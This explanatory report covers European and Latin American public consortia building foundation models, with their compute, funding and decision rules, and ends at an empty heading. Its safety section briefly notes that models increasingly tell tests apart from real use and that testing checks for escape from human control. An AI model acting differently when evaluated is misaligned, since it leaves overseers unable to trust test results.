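# Multinational public consortia for building foundation models, and how they govern safety

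## Foundation models, public consortia and the programmes they are compared with

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks, such as translation, programming or answering questions. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable ones. In the past few years, governments, universities and firms, most of them in Europe, have also started to form public consortia, which are groups that jointly build foundation models with public money and on public supercomputers. The partners in a consortium answer to different governments, and they have to agree on what to train, how to test it, whether to release it and who is responsible for any damage it causes. A private lab settles these matters inside one company.

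### Building a foundation model

Foundation models go through much the same stages everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration into a product, release, and monitoring afterwards. Switzerland's Apertus is a convenient example because its developers (the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre) published almost everything about it when they released it in September 2025.

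Developers first collect text, images or sound, largely from the web, then remove duplicates and anything they do not want the model to learn, which can include personal data, copyrighted work and dangerous knowledge. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1,811 languages. The developers left out pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older copies of the web as well. The requests sent to check those opt-outs set off alarms at internet providers because the traffic resembled an attack, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). If the providers had blocked the computing centre's addresses, unrelated research on the same machine would also have lost its connections.

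Pre-training comes next, and it takes most of the computing. The model is a network of simple computing units, and each connection between them has a strength, called a weight. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The Apertus team left some tokens out of this comparison to keep the model from memorising passages. After enough repetitions the weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone who has them can run it and alter it. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes and fit on a pocket drive.

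Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this uses. A standard rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Each token costs about two operations per weight on its way through the network, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out the corrections. For Apertus the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the 10^25 above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 by the estimate of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures. That is some 80 times as much.

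Training Apertus used up to 4,096 graphics processors (GPUs). At full scale, each processed 723 tokens a second, a rate at which the whole corpus would take 5.8 million GPU hours. Coles and colleagues report that the run took over 6 million GPU hours across roughly three months.

Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then reward it for outputs that people or automatic checks approve. They also train it to refuse some requests. Between rounds they test what the model can do and what harm it could help with. Good results on these tests do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

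Developers can release a model through their own website or programming interface and keep the weights private, or they can release open weights, which anyone may download. Besides the weights, the Apertus team published its training code, data scripts and intermediate versions of the model.

### Why countries pool resources

Cost, the usual explanation for building jointly, applies more to leading models than to respectable ones, which are no longer very expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for chips of the same generation as those used to train Apertus, which Switzerland built alone. At that price, the final Apertus run would have cost between $9 million and $18 million. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International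 AI Safety Report 2026*, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year.

The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute only about $500 million of it, or 10%, to the final runs of released models. The rest went on other work such as experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Two Chinese companies with far smaller budgets, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent 12% and 23% on final runs. A latecomer might be able to skip much of the exploration by copying what has already worked, and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

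*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) broke down the full development cost of a few models and put research staff, including equity, at 29–49%, computing hardware at 47–64% and energy at 2–6%. If a public project has a similar cost structure, a grant of supercomputer time covers about half to 70% of its costs, and the project needs other funding for the rest, including salaries.

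*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the economic case for sharing by comparing training to writing a book and inference (running the finished model for users) to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries gain most by sharing that part, and each can then run the model for itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests sharing pre-training, specialist data, data cleaning and expert labelling. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) observes that earlier public projects, working separately, produced models for particular languages but split the available resources so finely that none had enough compute to reach the frontier.

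Countries also have a political motive. If a country relies on foreign models, the supplier may cut off access, and the protection of its data depends on foreign law. Seven states started the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in December 2026. The Élysée's launch statement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), cites both motives, appealing to technological sovereignty and to resources that "no single European country or company can assemble in isolation".

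It is less clear whether pooling resources would bring a group of mid-sized countries to the frontier. The OECD essay argues that they can still afford the training costs. It reports that the EU has committed over €20 billion to AI computing, and that Europe had 5% of the world's AI computing power in October 2025, while US firms had nearly three-quarters. But spending by the leading companies has risen since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before. Much of that money goes to serving paying users, so these figures overstate what a training project needs. Even so, a consortium with present budgets would probably remain some way behind the frontier unless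 it found cheaper methods. The OECD essay argues that this is possible, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the leaders while spending less.

### What counts as a public consortium

A public consortium is a group whose members come from several countries and build a model together, mostly with public money or public computing time. Examples include EUROPA, EFAI and OpenEuroLLM, which has 20 European institutions. Some other arrangements look similar but differ in who makes the decisions.

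Apertus is a national public model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues reasonably describe their team as a publicly funded academic consortium, but the institutions that led it are all Swiss, and none had to negotiate with another government. Subsidised companies may also train models on public machines. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology firm, built its TildeOpen model on a European supercomputer after winning computing time in a European Commission competition. Tilde owns the model, although the public paid for much of the computing.

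A shared computing centre supplies machines, and its users build the models. The main European example is EuroHPC, a joint undertaking, which is a legal body that the EU sets up to run a shared research programme. EuroHPC buys supercomputers with the participating states and allocates time on them. Bas and Acelas (2024), in *Compute for Good*, also call it a public-private consortium because it pools supercomputing resources. A public consortium may well train its models on EuroHPC's machines, in which case the owner of the hardware and the builder of the model are different bodies with different powers.

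### What safety governance covers

For a project like this, safety governance means settling five matters and settling who decides each of them.

Safety governance begins before training, with the choice of a model's size, training data and abilities. Leaving material on pathogens out of the training data is a safety decision, and so is training a model to operate a computer by itself.

Testing for dangerous capabilities checks whether the finished model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could escape human control. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. A bad test result matters only if somebody has a duty to act on it. Companies write such duties into safety frameworks, which are published rules that link dangerous capability levels to required safeguards.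 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

Securing the weights means preventing outsiders, and partners without permission, from copying them. This matters even for a project that plans to publish its weights, because testing may reveal a reason to hold the model back, and the project can do that only if nobody has already taken a copy.

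Releasing a model with open weights is hard to reverse. Developers cannot recall the weights, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and misuse goes unmonitored. A company that offers its model only through its own interface can still withdraw it or add a filter after release.

Finally, somebody has to receive reports of harm, repair what can still be repaired, and carry the legal responsibility. The AI Act calls this party the provider, but in a consortium with 20 partners it is not obvious who that is.

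### The earlier programmes

States have pooled money and expertise for large technical projects before, and advocates of AI consortia borrow the names. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, drew up an institutional blueprint; Public AI's *Airbus for AI* makes the case for a global strategy among middle powers. Eight programmes are useful for comparison:

- Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, to do fundamental research on a scale that, as the London think tank Chatham House puts it, no single country could afford. It had 25 member states by 2025.
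- The European Space Agency (ESA) dates from 1975, when ten countries merged their rocket and satellite efforts. It now has 23 member states.
- Airbus began in 1970 as a French and West German partnership, which Spanish and British firms later joined. European governments put in capital and coordinated their industrial policies to create a rival to Boeing, a history that Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan invoke in the Taipei Times (2025) to argue for an AI equivalent.
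- Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system, an alternative to the American GPS. The EU owns it and pays for it, ESA handles much of the development, and it has offered services since 2016.
- ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement in 2006.
- Urenco enriches uranium for power stations. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop the centrifuge technology jointly.
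- The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 with EU funding and more than a hundred institutions. It set out to simulate the brain on supercomputers and to build shared tools for neuroscience.
- The Human Genome Project sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, in laboratories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China.

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sets out a vision for a "CERN for AI" and lists the choices the phrase leaves open, such as whether the project would replace or complement private development and how to commercialise the results. Brundage was not sure the term was worth keeping. Wright worries that the parallel with CERN gives people false confidence that they know how to build an international body for AI.

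The older programmes are useful mainly as evidence of how states behave when they share costs and control, and are weaker guides to the technology. Nobody can copy the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, so physicists who want to use it have to work with CERN, and a country that leaves gives up its place there. A partner who leaves an AI consortium can take a copy of the whole model on a portable drive. Urenco is a closer comparison, since a centrifuge design is also information that someone can carry off. CERN also does pure science, whereas AI safety involves values and social effects. Chatham House points out that some risks become apparent only when a model is in use.

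Airbus also differs in that an aviation regulator must certify each new type of aircraft before it enters passenger service, so an outside body checks the result even when the partners quarrel over factories. EU law puts duties on the developer of a foundation model but requires no such certification before release, so a consortium has no equivalent check unless it supplies one itself.

Foundation models also develop faster than the programmes they are compared with. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to design and build the Large Hadron Collider over a decade. The Apertus team started its training campaign in early 2025 and released the model that September. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier on an index of cyber capabilities. Epoch AI also sees economic reasons against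 any training run longer than about nine months. A council that meets twice a year might discuss a given model only once before a better one overtakes it. Hardware takes longer to build. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, and a typical one costs $38 billion up front. The older programmes offer more useful lessons for decisions of that size, about where to build and who pays.

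## The consortia building models today

At the end of 2026, three European consortia are working on foundation models. OpenEuroLLM has released small ones, EUROPA expects to release a large one in 2027, and EFAI has money and promises of computing time but no working laboratory yet. Latam-GPT is a similar project in Latin America. All of them follow BigScience, which in 2022 trained what was then one of the largest open models.

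### BigScience and BLOOM

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran the BigScience research workshop with French public research bodies. More than 1,000 researchers took part, mostly as volunteers. France contributed computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Between March and July 2022, the team used 384 GPUs there to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. The training data comprised 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six gives an estimated training compute of about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

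In late March 2022, less than three weeks after BLOOM's training began, DeepMind published its Chinchilla study, which found that a fixed amount of compute produces the best model when there are about 20 training tokens for each weight. BLOOM had about two, but BigScience had already settled the model's size, and starting again would have wasted part of the grant. The paper that introduced BLOOM reports that the model performed about as well on English tasks as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and worse than newer models such as Meta's OPT.

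BigScience had an easier political task than later consortia because one country supplied the supercomputer and no governments had to bargain over shares in it. But it had no permanent staff, and it never trained a larger follow-up model.

### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM started in February 2025 and runs for three years. Its final models are due in 2028 and are meant to cover 35 languages. The project's budget is €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. Jan Hajič, a computational linguist at Charles University in Prague, coordinates the 20 partners. Silo AI, a Finnish company that the American chipmaker AMD bought for $665 million, co-leads the project. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* lists the other members, which include a dozen universities, companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha Research and France's LightOn, and four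 EuroHPC computing centres.

OpenEuroLLM spent its first year mainly on preparation. According to its *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the partners wrote software for training and testing models on several supercomputers, so that the project would not depend on one machine. They also put candidate training data on three of those machines so that each team does not have to download and store its own copy.

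The models the project had released by March 2026 were research tools. One group lets researchers compare results between languages, using models with 2 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The project trained another group of the same size on 4 trillion tokens each to find out how much of each language to include in the training mix. This is sensible because discovering a wrong mix takes less compute with a small model than with a large one. Each of the longer runs took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what Apertus needed.

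In March, OpenEuroLLM was planning a model with 8 billion weights, followed by a larger one. It had secured time on four EuroHPC supercomputers for the rest of the project, but Hajič still called the shortage of compute for the final models a significant challenge. Inside IT's *Europa lanciert erstes KI-Sprachmodell* (2026) reported in December that the consortium had launched Prelude 9B, the first in a new family of language models. It has 9 billion weights, close to the size planned in March. The project has about a year left to produce a much larger model.

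### EUROPA

EUROPA is a smaller consortium that plans to build a larger model. The European Commission opened a contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, in February 2026 and chose EUROPA as the winner on 19 June (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The winner must build an open-source model that has more than 400 billion parameters (weights) and covers all 24 official EU languages.

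Domyn, a company founded in Milan in 2016 and formerly called iGenius, leads the consortium. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports, names two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation as the other members and puts the planned model at about 500 billion parameters. Heise's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists an earlier Domyn model with 355 billion parameters.

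Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, promised to release the model within a year, according to Marchandon in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*. That would be by June 2027. Sharka also said the model would be fully reproducible, and he expected governments to start signing data-supply agreements within weeks.

The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). In an earlier contest, four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million hours of computing time, LUMI reported. Because the new prize goes to a single project, that project has a much better chance of training a large model.

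A 2.5% share of EuroHPC's four largest GPU machines for a year would give EUROPA roughly 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if it used them at 40% of peak, or about twice the compute used to train Apertus. The four machines (JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5) have about 54,000 GPUs between them, and JUPITER's are much faster than most of the others. Together they peak at around 3.7 × 10^19 FLOP per second in the number format common in AI training. Machines that EuroHPC has on order would raise the estimate, while experiments and failed runs would reduce the compute left for the final model.

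This explains why the call for proposals recommended a "mixture of experts", a design that divides the network into many parts and sends each token through only a few of them. In the 6 × N × D rule, N then counts only the weights that each token passes through. An ordinary model with 500 billion weights would use up EUROPA's share after about 4 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the number Apertus was trained on. If each token passed through only a tenth of the weights, the same share would be enough for about 40 trillion tokens.

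Domyn also has its own supercomputer, Colosseum, which it built with Nvidia in southern Italy. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* that the company had raised about $1.1 billion, some 90% of it borrowed, to expand the machine. At the typical price per megawatt of a gigawatt data centre, $1.1 billion would pay for about 29 megawatts, which is probably enough for more than 10,000 modern chips. EUROPA's share of EuroHPC comes to about 1,350 chips. If Domyn used the expanded Colosseum for this model, the private contribution could easily be larger than the public one, and EUROPA would look more like a subsidised company than a public consortium. Domyn, whose backers include the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, declined to tell Reuters how it is funding the project.

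### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI has a broader purpose than either of the others. The Élysée describes it as an open, non-profit research laboratory for work that pays off too slowly for venture capital and is too demanding for universities. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026.

The founders say the initial funding is more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of this over five years. They include AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, that time would be worth $150 million to $300 million a year. Over five years, this would be about as much as the private money, or somewhat more.

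But the public contribution is less certain than the private one. Paperjam's *IA*, an article from Luxembourg, reported the day after the launch that each state's exact commitment was not yet settled. The states also need approval for a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), the legal body that will run the laboratory. The Commission has promised to speed up the approval.

The European Frontier AI Initiative (EFAI) is already late. The European Commission mentioned it in its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 and convened a forum of outside experts whose findings, the Commission says, would inform it. In November 2025, France, Germany and the Commission announced the EFAI laboratory around the time of a summit in Berlin. A Franco-German note on the summit, published by the Council of the EU (2025), lists frontier AI among the areas where Europe should advance.

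At that point the organisers meant to launch it in the first quarter of 2026. In January, *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) gave the date as late March. By February there was a list of research interests, but no decision on funding, location or leadership, according to *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The lab launched eight months after the planned date, with "Future" replacing "Frontier" in its name. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations are expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027, about a year and a half after the announcement.

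During the eight-month wait, the organisers went from two founding states to seven and secured most of the initial money from private partners. The laboratory also has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). But at their usual rate of growth, frontier training costs would have more than doubled over those eight months. EUROPA went from an open call to a winner in four months, but its path was much simpler because the Commission could choose one applicant without needing seven governments to found an institution.

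Before the delay, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, welcomed the plan in its analysis *Frontier AI initiative*. CFG argued that a non-profit could try research directions that companies neglect, under less pressure to release products. It also quoted the goal of making EFAI the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. EFAI may achieve that, but the companies spend far more. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about as much on compute and infrastructure every ten or eleven days in the third quarter of 2026 as EFAI's founders have announced in initial funding.

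EFAI might never build a general-purpose language model. The research interests Bertuzzi listed in February were reinforcement learning (training by reward), agents, AI for robots and other physical systems, and "world models", which predict how an environment will change. The launch announcement also mentions going beyond large language models and creating start-ups. Germany is also funding competing teams through its innovation agency, SPRIND, so EFAI is not its only attempt to develop alternatives.

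### Latam-GPT

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads Latam-GPT, with universities, libraries and public bodies from across Latin America as partners. They presented the first version in Santiago in February 2026. It cost about $550,000, less than 2% of OpenEuroLLM's budget, and most of the money came from the regional development bank CAF.

The project could be so cheap because the team started with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, and trained it further on regional texts, mainly in Spanish and Portuguese. The team rented computing power from Amazon's cloud service. A public machine at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile is meant to take over the computing later.

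A group that wants a model to know local law, history and speech can get much of that by training someone else's open-weight model further on local data. But it inherits whatever the original developer put in or left out, and it can't be sure that future versions will be open. EUROPA is paying to train a model from scratch to avoid this dependence.

### What 100 million GPU-hours can train

A year has 8,760 hours, so EFAI's planned allowance would keep this many chips running continuously:

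100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

A current data-centre chip of the kind in JUPITER performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Training rarely gets near the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, a year of EFAI's computing time gives:

11,400 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The 40% may be slightly high. At the efficiency of the Apertus run, EFAI would get about 1.0 × 10^26. The type of chip matters more. An hour on Leonardo's older GPUs provides about a third as much compute as an hour on JUPITER's, and an hour on Nvidia's newest chips provides more than twice as much as JUPITER's. It is therefore hard to estimate how much compute a promise in GPU-hours will provide until the states name the machines.

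| Training run or computing allowance | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM reference model (2 billion weights, 4 trillion tokens) | 5 × 10^22 |
| BLOOM, 2022 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Apertus, 2025 | 6 × 10^24 |
| EUROPA's full share of EuroHPC, one year | 1 × 10^25 |
| EFAI's planned GPU-hours, one year | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about three and a half times EFAI's annual compute allowance. Grok 4 is well over a year old, and companies seldom publish their training compute, so any figure for the largest runs of late 2026 is a guess. If compute since Grok 4 had grown only as fast as training costs generally do, the largest run would now take around 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 20 years of EFAI's allowance.

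EFAI also could not put all its hours into one model. If it gave final training runs the same shares of its compute that Denain and Wu found companies give, it would have between 1.4 × 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the final training of all the models it releases in a year. The hours would also come from machines in several countries, and training one model across distant sites is much harder than training it in one building.

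EFAI therefore couldn't match the largest private training runs in size, but it could still train a good model. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours for the final run of V3, the December 2024 model that brought it close to the American leaders. EFAI would have 35 times as many GPU-hours every year. Whether it could use them as well as DeepSeek did would depend mostly on its engineers, and €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year, has to cover their pay and many other expenses.

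### What the AI gigafactories would add

The EU's main response to the shortage of compute is to build AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI. The Commission opened bidding for up to seven of them in July 2026. According to *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* (Loupia, 2026), 18 member states support the plan. EuroHPC handles the deployment, and the EU widened its mandate for this purpose earlier in 2026.

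Each gigafactory would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, about four times as many as the biggest EuroHPC machine. At the speed assumed above, one gigafactory would deliver about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, nine times EFAI's planned allowance. Adding a tenth of that would roughly double the allowance.

The funding is much less certain. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the EU was offering €10 billion of public funding and hoped to attract €20 billion from private investors. In *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, Stan (2026) put the amount committed at about €1 billion. Even the full €30 billion (around $34 billion) is less than the typical price of a single gigawatt data centre.

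A gigafactory would also not automatically help a public consortium. Investors who supply two-thirds of the money will want paying customers, so a consortium without much cash would need computing hours reserved for it. In its analysis, CFG assumes that the gigafactories will supply computing power to the laboratory that became EFAI, but that would require an agreement with their operators.

The chips would still come from American companies, as Stan points out, and those companies already have ties to the consortia. AMD owns the co-leader of OpenEuroLLM and is a founding partner of EFAI, and Nvidia helped Domyn build Colosseum. Public ownership of a data centre protects a country if a foreign AI company withdraws its model, but protects it less if the US government restricts exports of the next generation of chips.

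### How capable the models are

No public consortium has yet released a model that competes with the best private ones. EUROPA and EFAI have no results to judge. OpenEuroLLM's models are so small that they are best compared with the small open-weight models that companies publish alongside their larger ones. Latam-GPT builds on a model from 2024, so it starts more than two years behind the current leaders in reasoning and programming, even if it gains regional knowledge.

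OpenEuroLLM's best result so far is MixtureVitae, a training set it built with several partners using only permissively licensed material. OpenEuroLLM reports that models trained on it match or beat those trained on strong datasets without that restriction, such as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and do especially well on mathematics and code. These results come from small models. If they hold for large ones, later public projects can respect copyright without giving up much capability. However, large training runs need far more text, and permissively licensed sources may run out.

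Domyn has released one model since winning the contest, Domyn Edge, which came out in October 2026. The company trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens using the Leonardo supercomputer. That took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, slightly less than BLOOM. EUROPA's full share of EuroHPC would provide nearly 40 times as much compute, so Domyn Edge is weak evidence about how the larger model will turn out.

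Under the call, EUROPA's target is a model that would outperform the state of the art on a range of tasks. The European Commission associates 400 billion parameters with the most advanced systems, but that figure is out of date. Meta released an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters in July 2024, and a year later the Chinese company Moonshot released one with a trillion. Size alone is also a poor measure of quality, as BLOOM showed.

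Sharka argues that Europe already has enough machines to build EUROPA because training takes far less computing than serving hundreds of millions of users. This is true of a final training run, but the comparison excludes the experiments that come before it. EUROPA can avoid those only by copying methods published by others.

EUROPA's closest competitors will be the Chinese open-weight models, which European companies can also download for free. The best of them are only months behind the leading closed models. With about 10^25 FLOP and published methods, EUROPA could plausibly produce a good general model in 2027, but it looks unlikely to beat the leaders overall. It has a better chance of standing out in smaller EU languages, such as Maltese or Irish, where private developers have less reason to invest and governments may hold texts that nobody else can use.

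## How member states and partners make decisions

A consortium's legal form largely determines who votes and on what. Governments set up CERN by treaty and EuroHPC under EU law, and Airbus began as a partnership of national firms that later became one company. OpenEuroLLM's 20 partners work together under contracts that come with an EU grant.

### CERN: a treaty organisation

Each member state sends up to two delegates to CERN's highest body, the Council, and has one vote regardless of how much it pays. These rules are in the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), in the version that took effect in 1971.

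To build a new accelerator, the Council has to define it as a "programme", with its own financial and administrative rules, and approve it by two-thirds of all member states (currently 17 of 25). A state that stays away in effect votes no. Each state tells the Council which programmes it will join and pays only for those. Of the states present and voting, two-thirds must approve the budget, and a simple majority is enough for most other matters if more than half of the states with a vote attend. The Council tries to get close to unanimity, although these rules would let seven states decide most matters for all 25 if only 13 attended.

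Between Council meetings, a Director-General runs the laboratory as its chief executive and legal representative. The Council can appoint or dismiss a Director-General by a two-thirds vote of all member states, but no single government may give instructions to the Director-General or the staff.

Every three years the Council sets a scale of contributions based on each state's average net national income over the latest three years with available statistics. It can cap the largest shares and reduce those of poorer members. In 2022 Germany, Britain and France paid about 48% of the total and had three of the 23 votes. A state loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined.

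The smaller states can outvote the large contributors but can't make them join a new programme. In 1968 Britain declined to take part in CERN's next big accelerator. It rejoined after CERN proposed a cheaper design next to the existing laboratory, and the Council approved the accelerator in 1971.

CERN's rules are also hard to change, because every member state has to accept an amendment in writing. Amendments that the Council recommended in December 1967 took effect in January 1971. An AI consortium with the same rule could train several generations of models between finding a flaw in its treaty and fixing it.

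### EuroHPC: a joint undertaking

The European Commission and each participating state have one representative on EuroHPC's Governing Board. Under the statutes the EU adopted in 2021 (available on EUR-Lex), members must seek consensus and vote if they can't reach it. The Commission casts half of all votes as a single block on behalf of the EU, so it can stop any proposal but can't pass one alone.

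How the states divide the other half depends on the subject:

- On general business, such as the administrative budget or the rules for using the EU's share of the machines, every state has an equal vote. A decision needs the Commission and at least half of the states, and absent states count against it.
- On the plans for buying supercomputers and the choice of host sites, only EU members vote. A decision needs the Commission and 55% of those members, which together must have at least 65% of their population.
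- On calling for tenders, choosing the winning bid, and selling or closing a machine, states vote in proportion to what they contributed to that machine. A decision needs 75% of all votes.
- On research funding, a proposal has to pass twice, once with equal votes for all participating states and once under the population rule.

Suppose three countries supplied 60%, 30% and 10% of the states' contributions to a supercomputer. They would hold 30%, 15% and 5% of the votes, and the Commission would hold the other 50%. The Commission and the largest contributor together have 80%, so they can choose a supplier against the wishes of the other two states. Without the largest contributor, the others have 70%, which is not enough. Any state that contributed more than half of the national share therefore has a veto, and that state will often be the host country.

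This suits expensive hardware, because a country that pays for most of a machine can't lose control of it to countries that paid little. It would work less well for a model, whose value comes from data, staff and ideas as well as money. The statutes count contributions in kind only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them in advance, so a university that supplied the best engineers would probably have few votes.

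A joint undertaking can do only what its founding law allows. The EU had to amend the regulation that governs EuroHPC before EuroHPC could take on the AI gigafactories, because its board could not add them by a vote. EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2025)414* (2025) reproduces the proposed text.

### Airbus: from a partnership to a company

France's Aérospatiale and West Germany's Deutsche Airbus founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970. They chose a French legal form for firms that want to cooperate on one activity and otherwise stay independent, the *groupement d'intérêt économique*. Spain's CASA joined in 1971 and British Aerospace in 1979. From then on the French and German firms held 37.9% each, the British 20% and the Spanish 4.2%. Airbus Industrie sold the aircraft and coordinated the work, while the partners kept their own factories and most of the engineers.

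The weakness of this arrangement was that the partners both owned Airbus and supplied it. As owners they wanted cheap parts, but each also wanted a good price for the wings or fuselage sections it made. None had to show the others its costs, and the managers in Toulouse couldn't work out what an aircraft cost to build. They couldn't order a partner to move work to a cheaper plant, and any large decision needed the agreement of all the main partners.

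Airbus grew under this system for almost three decades. But in 1997 Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas, and Airbus wanted to develop a very large airliner, the A380, at a cost of more than $10 billion. The partners agreed that year to form a single company, but it took them until 2001, partly because the national firms were negotiating mergers of their own. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into EADS, which then owned 80% of the new Airbus company. Britain's BAE Systems owned the other 20%.

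The new company, EADS, had managers who could see the costs and give orders to the factories, but it still split its top posts by nationality, with a French and a German chairman and a French and a German chief executive. In 2006, deliveries of the A380 slipped by about two years because the wiring did not fit. Engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse had used different versions of the design software, and nobody had made them use the same one. EADS moved to a single chairman and a single chief executive in 2007.

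AI partners could make similar mistakes at lower cost. Teams can train parts of a project with incompatible software, and a partner can keep its data-cleaning methods to itself, as the aircraft firms did with their costs. A company can order an end to both practices, but only if the partners first transfer their staff and equipment to it. Universities and national computing centres are usually unable or unwilling to do so, which is one reason so many European projects are grant consortia.

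### OpenEuroLLM: a grant consortium

A grant consortium works under two contracts. In the grant agreement, the partners promise the EU a set of results by certain dates in return for funding. One partner acts as coordinator, dealing with the funder, submitting the results and passing on the payments. The partners also sign a consortium agreement among themselves on how to vote, share results and settle disputes.

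A consortium's coordinator has limited power over the other partners. Charles University, which coordinates OpenEuroLLM, can't dismiss another partner's engineers or take over a computing centre. Its main way to influence partners is to remind them what they promised the EU.

Consortium agreements are usually confidential, but many European research projects adapt a template called DESCA. OpenEuroLLM's agreement may have different rules. In the template's version for larger projects, every partner has one vote in a general assembly. Two-thirds of the partners must attend, and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast. With 20 partners, at least 14 must attend, and if all 14 vote, ten can pass a decision. A partner can veto a decision that would severely affect its own work, deadlines, costs or other legitimate interests.

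Grant consortia are quick to set up because they need no treaty, new law or merger. They work well as long as the plan doesn't need to change much. For a substantial change, the coordinator has to ask the funder for an amendment, and under the EU's standard terms the funder has 45 days to reply. This could matter because new research can quickly make a plan outdated, as happened with BigScience's choice of model size less than three weeks into training.

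The partners also remain separate employers with their own interests, and their contract ends with the grant. OpenEuroLLM's contract ends in January 2028, about when its final models are due. If someone finds a serious fault in one of those models after that, the general assembly may no longer exist to decide what to do.

### The Human Brain Project

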